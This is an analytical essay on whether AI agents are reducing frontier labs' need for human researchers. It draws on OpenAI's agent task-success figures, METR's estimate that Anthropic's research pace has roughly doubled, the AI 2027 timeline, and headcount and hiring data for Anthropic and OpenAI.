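If computing power is the limit, a lab can reach a point where, because of agents, one more average researcher adds almost nothing. The lab would then stop increasing its research staff and spend the money on chips. Junior researchers would suffer first, since agents can carry out experiments that others have chosen. Senior researchers with good judgement would become more valuable, because each would direct more computing power. A researcher who directs $500 million of experiments a year, and gets 10% more out of them than the next-best candidate would, is worth $50 million a year, or $500 million with ten times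 the chips.

Before agents, however, a low σ could favour hiring researchers, because labs added chips faster than people could learn to use them well, and people were often the scarce input. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) notes that if compute replaces scientists less easily than in its model, the best investment plan might include more scientists. The same lab could therefore have been right to hire as many researchers as it could find in 2023 and to stop once agents made labour plentiful.

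If σ is high, extra labour keeps raising output, so a lab has reason to hire more people at every level, including beginners, and pay should rise broadly instead of only at the top. But agents can also supply that labour. If agents do 99 of the 100 units of labour in the earlier example and can also do the one unit that people do, dismissing all the people reduces output by 0.9% at σ = 2 and 0.01% at σ = 0.5. So even if labour and chips are easy to substitute for each other, researchers' jobs depend on work that agents cannot do, as in the task-based models.

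Agents also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so how a lab divides its chips is some evidence of whether it thinks it needs more labour or more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently expected more from the extra labour than from the experiments it displaced. However, the share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, so the increase shows only that OpenAI wanted more agents when it had very few, not that it would value later increases as much.

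### The very large pay offers of 2025

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was describing a competitor's offers to his own staff, so the figure may not be exact. Still, if good judgement about experiments is scarce and each good decision applies to a very large stock of chips, one would expect offers of this size to a few people. For a lab that spends $5 billion a year on experiments, $100 million is 2% of that annual spending.

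Several other explanations fit researchers' high pay equally well. An employer may be paying for what a researcher learned at a leading lab about which ideas worked and, just as usefully, which expensive ones failed. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mentions talent poaching as one possible reason no AI company has kept a lead for long. An employer might also pay to weaken a rival, or to attract recruits who want to work with someone famous. A large company that has fallen behind may be willing to pay far more than a researcher would normally be worth, because otherwise the chips it has already bought would go to waste.

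Pay data could help to separate these explanations. If labs are buying judgement, they should also make large offers to outstanding people who have never worked at a competitor, and the premium should last for years. If they are buying secrets, the large offers should go to people with recent inside knowledge of a competitor, whose market value should fall within months of leaving it. A general shortage of researchers would also raise the pay of average ones, which can't be judged from a few very large offers. The offers also date from before agents did much of the labs' research, so they are evidence about the value of human judgement when AI could not yet supply it.

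## How much research work AI agents do in the labs now

Forecasts of lab staffing start from the point at which agents do most of the research. By autumn 2026, the frontier labs had reached that point for coding but not for research as a whole. AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's agents ran for about three times as many hours as its research staff worked. But people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and without help, agents finished fewer than half of the medium-sized tasks that researchers gave them.

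### What OpenAI's 46% measures

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures. In November 2026, it estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

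OpenAI described its method in a report two months earlier, and it presumably used a similar one for the October figures. An AI agent classifies the sessions, looking for evidence of whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI sorts the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. In September, OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

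Leaving out uncertain cases can make the reported success rate much too high or too low. Suppose researchers hand over 100 tasks, the classifier finds a clear outcome for 50 of them, and agents completed 23 of those 50. The reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 73%, depending on how many of the other 50 the agents completed.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. If they keep the hardest ones for themselves, agents would do worse on a random sample of the lab's work. OpenAI noticed that staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, so October's tasks may have been harder than March's. If so, the doubling from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved.

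"Without help" is a strict standard, and an agent that needs one correction can still save a researcher most of a day. In the six months before the September report, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. A manager deciding how many engineers to hire would count these tasks as partial successes, even though they fall short of full automation.

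Use of agents has grown faster than their success rate. In mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. By November the median was $2,400, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Use was already very uneven in August, when the 90th percentile was more than $7,000, about twelve times the median. A minority of researchers therefore directs a large part of the agents' work, and losing one of them could set the lab back more than losing several colleagues who use agents lightly.

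Agents at OpenAI began working more total hours than people in about June. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, or 76% of the combined hours. That is close to the 80% at which the hypothetical lab described earlier could either shrink or grow, although the 76% measures hours rather than results.

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to look at what the agents were doing. In January most of their output was code for research and infrastructure. By August they were producing more of everything, and technical help and run monitoring had grown notably, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. Output is an imperfect measure of how much planning agents do, since a decision to drop a project takes a few sentences and its code may take thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI says that people set the priorities,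 judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

The growth in technical help from AI agents has already changed some jobs. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel where people asked the questions instead. The people who used to answer them evidently had other work, so this kind of change would not show up in headcount.

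### Why a 27-hour time horizon is compatible with failure at three-hour tasks

Agents look much more capable in outside tests than OpenAI's 46% suggests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of the tasks it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, fail to finish more than half of tasks that take two to four hours.

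The two results measure different things. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer. A researcher's request may be vague, depend on a decision from last week's meeting, and involve a large codebase the agent has never seen. The human times also differ, because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while a lab's own researcher already knows the code and is likely to be faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take an outsider a day or two.

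Models did worse on the more open-ended, hard-to-score tasks that METR added to its tests. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, a normal part of research at a lab. Its own researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and they were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too.

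A likely reason for the gap is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. It works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as with code or a mathematical proof. A computer can't quickly check whether a new research direction is a good choice. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and wants much more research on how far short they fall.

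Epoch AI, which studies AI rather than building models, ran a similar test on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

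Even with an average of 82%, someone who knows the subject still has to find and fix what is missing. The weaknesses that Epoch AI found in the models' work on research tasks would also cause problems at a lab. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A lab that uses agents to check other agents, as Anthropic does with its code reviewer, therefore cannot assume that the checker will recognise the better answer.

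### Writing most of the code without speeding up research

AI can write most of a lab's code without significantly speeding up its research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

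These findings are consistent because they measure different things. DeepMind's agents wrote more than half of the lines of code and completed about 12% of changes without a person. For example, AI might write all 200 lines of a change after an engineer explained what was wrong and rejected two earlier versions. All 200 lines would count as written by AI, but the change would not count as completed without a person.

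Finishing tasks is a stronger claim than writing code, because the result has to work. Even so, a high completion rate can save surprisingly little time. Suppose a group of researchers has 100 tasks that would take three hours each, or 300 hours in total. It gives them all to agents, which complete 46. The researchers spend half an hour per task on explaining it and checking the result, and then do the other 54 themselves:

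100 × 0.5 + 54 × 3 = 212 hours.

The group saves 88 hours, so this part of its work goes about 1.4 times as fast. If such tasks normally take 40% of the researchers' time and nothing else changes, their total output rises by only 13%. If explaining and checking took more than about 80 minutes per task, using the agents would take longer than doing the tasks without them.

The example's assumptions about the agents are pessimistic, since a failed attempt often leaves usable code and researchers can learn which tasks to hand over. But the example leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments, which would reduce the gain further. OpenAI found that each active experimenter was running more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It could not attribute the whole increase to agents because its computing power had grown too. Running more experiments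 also leads to more progress only if the additional ones are worth running.

DeepMind's view seemed to change within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The lab had released several models since the data for its October report were collected, so its agents may really have begun to make a difference.

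Both statements could also be true without any such change. If improvements were getting harder to find, AI could contribute a lot to each new model while progress continued at its old rate. A lab can also release models more often while each one improves less. An index tracked over several years is better evidence about the pace of research than a remark in an interview, particularly when the speaker has new models to promote. But an acceleration that began in October would take some months to show up in the index.

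### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that research has sped up is METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

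The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on which models are included. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make the acceleration smaller than it looks, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Unreleased models also matter, because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change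 in the rate.

METR allowed for all this by giving a wide range, and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

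The share of the acceleration due to AI is the least well-supported part of the argument. METR's figure of about 80% is a guess that METR calls substantially uncertain, and it applies only to October 2026. Other causes probably also contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. A lab that improves both its training data and its agents in the same year can't easily tell which made the next model better.

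Anthropic's estimates had been rising in the months before. In August it said in a public document that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version of the document was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

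Staff surveys are a poorer guide than these estimates, which at least use data on how fast models improve. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of employees' use of AI provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's previous research had shown that people's answers to such surveys tend to be badly calibrated. Anthropic employees' informal estimate of a roughly twelvefold uplift in their own work deserves the same caution.

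Some specialists had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

### Where the labs stand on AI 2027's timetable

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo began checking their *AI 2027* scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they calculated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario for each numerical prediction about 2025, with 100% meaning exactly on pace. They put overall progress at roughly 65%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

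The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% when they grouped related predictions into categories. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider that a worse indicator. In July, with more data, they raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%. If progress had continued at 65%, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

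METR's assessment led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to revise their August timelines on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7-fold, which they consider five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

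The arithmetic behind the 1.7 is easy to reconstruct. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. But the scenario's multipliers of 1.5 for early 2026 and 3 for January 2027 cover only algorithmic progress, so they are not directly comparable with a figure for progress as a whole. Under *AI 2027*'s assumption that algorithms account for half of progress, every 0.1 of extra overall speed requires 0.2 on the multiplier. The table puts the estimates on the same scale, and applies METR's 80% to both ends of its range:

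| Case | Overall pace with AI's help | AI R&D progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, early 2026 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, if progress is 1.3 times as fast | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, if AI causes less than half of a 1.9-fold pace | under 1.45 | under 1.9 |
| Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues' estimate | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| *AI 2027*, January 2027 | 2 | 3 |
| *AI 2027*, March 2027 | 2.5 | 4 |
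| Anthropic, if progress is 3 times as fast | 2.6 | 4.2 |

METR's range therefore covers more than a year of the scenario, from early 2026 to March 2027. The third row uses Tadepalli's estimate that extra computing power explains much of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues' own figure gives Anthropic a multiplier of about 2.4 in October 2026. A steady rise from 1.5 to 3 over the year would have reached 2.4 at about the same time, so this simple conversion puts Anthropic roughly on schedule. The five-month lead must come partly from their other modelling choices.

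DeepMind's October report would put that lab no further along than early 2026 in the *AI 2027* scenario, when the overall speed-up is only 25% and would be hard to detect in a noisy index. But the scenario describes the leading company, so a slower rival does not contradict it.

The grading and the November estimate differ by about ten months of the scenario's timeline, which is a large gap because the story's engineers go from necessary to superfluous in about five months. At 75% of the scenario's pace, counting from its publication in April 2025, the world in October 2026 would have reached about May 2026 in the story. Lifland and colleagues' November estimate puts Anthropic at about March 2027. Part of the explanation is that the grading covers many quantities, while the November estimate covers the speed of progress at a single lab and uses data on models the public has never seen. Progress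 may also have accelerated after the period the grading covered.

The agents themselves were at a stage that the scenario places before March 2027, by which time OpenBrain has a superhuman coder. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed a quarter of the tasks that involved code for serving models, and most changes at DeepMind still needed a person. Researchers' working days were closer to the scenario. OpenAI reported that a growing number of its staff were running four or more agents at once, much as every OpenBrain researcher manages a team of AIs in January 2027.

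If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic roughly doubled its pace with agents that still depended heavily on people. The lab in *AI 2027* reaches a similar speed only when AI is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering. The acceleration may be smaller than METR thinks, or doubling a lab's pace may take less automation than *AI 2027* assumes. In the second case, research could speed up much further while the lab still needed most of its researchers.

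## Headcount at the frontier labs since 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic hired quickly as agents took on more of their research. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, almost 18 times as many as in late 2023. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026, almost six times as many as in late 2023, and reportedly planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year.

### The figures and how far to trust them

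Anthropic's most reliable headcounts come from its share prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives two of them, roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. OpenAI's headcounts are less certain. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, attributes both the March figure and the plan for 8,000 employees to the Financial Times, which relied on two unnamed people. The news site The Information reported headcounts at both labs for 2023. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, provides an outside estimate for June 2026 in *How many employees does Anthropic have?*

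The prospectus also allows an estimate of Anthropic's headcount in September 2025. It gives revenue per employee over the preceding twelve months as $1.4 million. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts revenue for the first nine months of 2025 at $2.545 billion. The last quarter of 2024 probably added less than $0.6 billion, because revenue was growing and the first half of 2025 brought in only $1.163 billion. That makes a twelve-month total of $2.5 to $3.1 billion, which at $1.4 million per employee implies 1,800 to 2,200 employees.

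| Date | Lab | Employees | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | Anthropic | 85 | Reported (The Information) |
| February 2023 | OpenAI | 375 | Reported (The Information) |
| Late 2023 | Anthropic | 300 | Reported (The Information) |
| Late 2023 | OpenAI | 770 | Reported (The Information) |
| End of 2024 | Anthropic | about 940 | Official, from the prospectus (EconoTimes) |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | 1,800–2,200 | Calculated from official figures |
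| March 2026 | OpenAI | about 4,500 | Reported (Tetley) |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | about 4,750 | Outside estimate (Revelio Labs) |
| 30 September 2026 | Anthropic | about 5,300 | Official, from the prospectus (EconoTimes) |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI | about 8,000 | Reported plan (Tetley) |

Outside estimates can be far off. Revelio Labs counts 617 Anthropic employees in 2023, twice The Information's figure for late that year. Its June 2026 estimate is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's growth has slowed. Compared with the official September number, the estimate implies growth of about 55% a year, but if the true June headcount were 10% lower, Anthropic would have been growing 2.4-fold a year.

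Growth rates are easier to compare when they all cover a year:

| Lab | Period | Growth over the period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late 2023 to end of 2024 | 3.1-fold | about 3-fold |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 to September 2025 | 1.9- to 2.3-fold | 2.4- to 3.1-fold |
| Anthropic | September 2025 to September 2026 | 2.4- to 2.9-fold | 2.4- to 2.9-fold |
| OpenAI | February to late 2023 | 2.1-fold | about 2.5-fold |
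| OpenAI | Late 2023 to March 2026 | 5.8-fold | 2.1-fold |
| OpenAI | March to end of 2026 (plan) | 1.8-fold | 2.1-fold |

Anthropic's headcount growth has slowed only slightly from its 2024 pace, if at all, since the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In November 2024, before that release, Amodei said the company had deliberately slowed its hiring to maintain quality, after going from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year, according to Contrary Research. The slowdown can't have lasted long, since Anthropic added about 4,400 people over the next 21 months.

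OpenAI's plan would continue its earlier pace almost exactly, but that means adding about 3,500 people in a little over nine months, or twelve a day. It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept up that pace. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a job-board tracker, found 749 open roles on 21 August. At one hire per advert, that would cover two months of the plan. But companies sometimes fill several positions from one advert and leave other adverts up for years, so the count is evidence that OpenAI was still recruiting but can't be used to work out how fast.

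At Anthropic's growth rate, half its staff would have arrived within the last eight or nine months even if nobody had left. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports a similar figure from the investor Paul Kedrosky, a median tenure of about nine months. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 staff were therefore probably still learning how the company works.

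### OpenBrain's 3,000 employees

*AI 2027* gives its fictional lab about 3,000 employees in early 2026. If Anthropic grew steadily after September 2025, it passed 3,000 in February or March 2026, so the figure was almost exactly right for Anthropic. OpenAI was already about 50% larger than that.

The scenario's revenue forecast was also close. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, and Anthropic earned about $35.3 billion in the twelve months to September. Anthropic's revenue comes to $6.6 million for each of its 5,300 employees, while OpenBrain's would be almost $12 million per employee if its headcount stayed at 3,000 all year.

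At its current rate of growth, Anthropic would have between 13,000 and 15,000 employees in September 2027, the month in which OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the agents' work in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* gives no headcount for that month, so a lab of 15,000 would not contradict it unless most of the lab's researchers were still doing useful research.

### How many of them do research?

*AI 2027* and the takeoff models are mainly about research staff, but all the headcounts above cover whole companies, so they don't show how many researchers either lab has. Job adverts and CVs give some clues about the split, though they are much weaker evidence than a breakdown from the companies would be.

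*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter's analysis of job adverts, found that about 40% of open roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI were in sales and related work. If Anthropic had hired in that proportion since the end of 2024, about 1,700 of the people it added would be in sales and related work. The other 2,600 or so would include lawyers, accountants and recruiters as well as researchers and engineers.

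The two companies also sell differently, which makes their staff harder to classify. Anthropic was advertising mostly for conventional salespeople who close deals with large companies. OpenAI had 12.5 times as many openings as Anthropic for forward-deployed engineers, who work with customers to get the product running. These engineers write code and would probably be counted as "technical" in personnel statistics, but they don't contribute directly to the next model.

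Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's technical staff grew too. SuanNi, in *Anthropic’s Talent Profile*, summarises a recruiter's study of 1,680 CVs of Anthropic engineers. The company hired 686 of them in 2025, or 57 a month, and another 455 by June 2026, or roughly 76 a month. The study misses engineers who joined in 2025 and had already left, so the real increase in the hiring rate was probably smaller. Still, it suggests that Anthropic was hiring at least as many engineers as before while Claude wrote most of its code. Most of those in the study had at least 12 years' experience, and many came from Google and Meta to build infrastructure, so they may not be the kind of researchers the forecasts cover.

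Safety researchers are a small group at any lab. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that everyone working on AI safety at these companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. Job adverts are an especially poor guide to the size of this group. According to the newsletter, OpenAI's alignment team was not publicly hiring, but FirstIn lists an alignment researcher position that OpenAI had been advertising for two years by August 2026. OpenAI may always be looking for such researchers, may not have found suitable candidates, or may have left an outdated advert online.

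### Cuts and departures

Some labs also cut jobs. In October 2025, Meta eliminated about 600 positions in Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI division. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told employees that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would have more responsibility. Meta kept recruiting for the small group that builds its most advanced models.

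A month earlier xAI, which develops the Grok models, had dismissed about 500 people who labelled and explained training data. The company said it wanted specialists instead of generalists and would expand its team of specialists tenfold. As models improve, they have less to learn from examples of ordinary work, so the people who produce those examples may be among the first to lose their jobs.

Neither company cited the automation of research as the reason for its cuts. It may still have contributed, since a manager may want a smaller, faster team partly because agents now do the rest of the work. But going by the stated reasons, these cuts support the forecasts no more than an ordinary reorganisation would.

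OpenAI lost senior people in 2026 without a comparable round of layoffs. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, counts at least 11 executives and project leaders who left between April and mid-July. OpenAI had closed or downgraded exploratory projects in video generation, hardware and AI for science to concentrate on making money, particularly from business customers. A lab that changes focus this way can shrink some research teams while its total headcount rises.

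### Growth through sales to businesses

The simplest explanation for headcount growth during automation is that the labs needed people to sell their products. Fried reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026) that Anthropic has nearly 2,000 customers that pay at least $1 million a year and 250 that pay at least $10 million. Customers of that size usually negotiate contracts, ask for security reviews and expect support when the product fails. Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers that pay at least $100,000, and they provide 74% of revenue. If one commercial employee could handle ten of these customers, Anthropic would need about 1,200 people for this group alone.

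This fits the large share of sales roles in the job adverts. It would also make the companies' growth consistent with the forecasts, since a lab could double its sales force while its research staff shrank. It doesn't explain why Anthropic kept hiring engineers, although some of them presumably build products or keep the service running for customers.

Headcount also doesn't closely track revenue. In September 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 million per employee. At that rate, it would have needed about 25,000 people to earn what it earned a year later with 5,300. Almost half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it had less selling to do itself. Agents help as well, since Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic was closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. If agents keep improving at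 this work, rising sales may soon be a weaker reason to hire.

Figures showing research staff growing as fast as the rest of the company would count against this explanation. OpenAI may provide another test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its revenue was flat for two months and that its quarterly performance ran nearly 20% below internal projections. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that management now wants employees to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of new users. If sales drive hiring and revenue stays flat, OpenAI should hire more slowly in 2027. But it might add salespeople because sales are weak, so continued growth in research and engineering would be stronger evidence against the explanation than growth in total headcount.

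### Competition for talent

Labs may also hire people because a competitor would otherwise get them. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists Microsoft's president of AI platform and co-founders of OpenAI and xAI among Anthropic's recruits. *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Google's head of data centre design joined too. Anthropic doesn't always win this competition for staff, and OpenAI lost three leaders of its Stargate computing project to Meta.

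Competition explains staff moves better than it explains headcount growth. When a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, the two labs together employ as many people as before. For both to grow, they have to recruit from outside the small group of frontier labs or from the large companies that own some of them. Many of Anthropic's engineers came from companies such as Google and Meta, so competition could account for part of the growth in technical staff, but hiring a few famous executives makes no real difference to a total that rises by thousands.

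Anthropic pays its staff largely in shares, so hiring uses less cash than its personnel expenses suggest. Those expenses reached $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, almost six times as much as a year earlier. Pay in shares accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase and cash pay for only $510 million. Headcount probably grew less than threefold over the same period, so the average cost of an employee roughly doubled. Fierce competition for staff might explain that rise, but so might a steep increase in the value of the company's shares. Either way, Anthropic can expand its staff without using much of the cash it needs for chips. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the same six months, nearly three times as much as personnel.

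If competition were the main reason, labs would grow fastest in the jobs that rivals compete to fill. Equally rapid growth in customer support or accounting, where there are plenty of candidates, would count against this explanation. So would a lab that kept hiring at the same rate after its competitors had stopped. FirstIn's list is compatible with a shortage of technical people, because the ten positions OpenAI had advertised longest were all for researchers and engineers.

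### More useful people, or agents that can't yet replace them?

Two other explanations concern the research itself. Agents may have made people more valuable by letting each of them do more, as in the argument about the expanding 10%. Or agents may still do too little to affect how many people a lab needs, so it keeps hiring as before.

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported getting a lot more done, working outside their usual expertise and taking on tasks that nobody had got round to. This would fit with agents making people more useful, so that the lab takes on new work instead of doing the old work with fewer employees. According to a report that Sacra cites, the company has since gone into chip design with a team of 15 that uses Claude for engineering and design. A lab with more projects of this kind might want more people even if each project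 needed fewer. But the survey relied on employees' own impressions, and some of them worried that they were losing the technical skill they needed to supervise agents, which would eventually make extra people less valuable.

Part of the evidence that automation is shallow is that agents still fail at some work, including more than half of the medium-sized research tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. The steady growth rates in headcount are also consistent with shallow automation, but they would look the same if the labs had expanded their work enough to offset what agents took over.

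Wilmers and colleagues found that junior staff make up a shrinking share of the technical people Anthropic hires, which suggests that automation has already changed hiring. Agents may be replacing beginners while experienced engineers remain scarce, and total headcount can keep growing as long as the company hires enough experienced engineers.

Both explanations predict that labs will hire researchers now, but they differ on what happens as agents improve. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on medium-sized research tasks between March and October 2026. If agents make researchers more valuable, OpenAI's research teams should have wanted more people over those months, at least while they had enough computing power for the additional work. Recruitment should have started to slow if researchers were employed only because the agents were weak. Comparing the number of research staff at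 OpenAI in both months would help distinguish between the explanations, provided the company hadn't moved people for other reasons, such as closing projects.

Later observations would be more decisive. If teams with plenty of chips and many unfinished projects stopped replacing researchers who left, and this happened first where people used agents most, that would be strong evidence against the idea that agents make researchers more valuable. The shallow-automation explanation would fail if a lab kept expanding its research staff after agents could finish nearly all its research tasks without help, including choosing experiments. Such a lab would be paying for something other than research output, perhaps human oversight of agents it didn't trust, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

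## Anthropic's study of its own workforce

*How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published by Wilmers and colleagues on 16 October 2026, examines whether the lab still wants the same kinds of people, which total headcount cannot show. The researchers could study this because they had Anthropic's personnel records. They combined these with logs of AI use, output figures for particular jobs, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards for job applicants. They also interviewed 17 employees.

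### Fewer juniors in a company that tripled

Anthropic roughly tripled in size in a year, and its technical departments hired more people than before. But a much smaller share of the new technical staff were beginners:

| | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors among new technical hires | 27% | 9% |
| Juniors among all technical staff | 21% | 14% |
| Technical departments' share of all employees | 61% | 56% |

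Suppose a company with these percentages grows from 1,000 to 3,000 employees. Its technical staff grow from 610 to 1,680, and the juniors among them from 128 to 235. It then has almost twice as many juniors as at the start, but three times as many experienced technical staff.

The number of juniors joining each month probably fell. Their share of hires dropped to a third of its earlier level, so technical hiring would have had to triple to keep that number steady. In the recruiter's study of Anthropic engineers' CVs, monthly hires were only about a third higher in 2026 than in 2025, which would mean the number of new juniors fell by more than half. If juniors remain at 9% of hires, their share of the technical staff will keep falling from 14%.

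The table also helps explain why Anthropic grew. In the example, 1,070 of the 2,000 additional employees are technical, so sales and administration account for a little under half of the growth. Some of the technical staff may work with customers, but it is hard to attribute the whole increase to selling. IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026) reports that the company gives two reasons for the falling technical share: business departments naturally fill out as a company grows, and staff outside the technical departments can now build their own software. One salesperson told the interviewers they had made a dashboard in three or four hours, a task previously far beyond their abilities.

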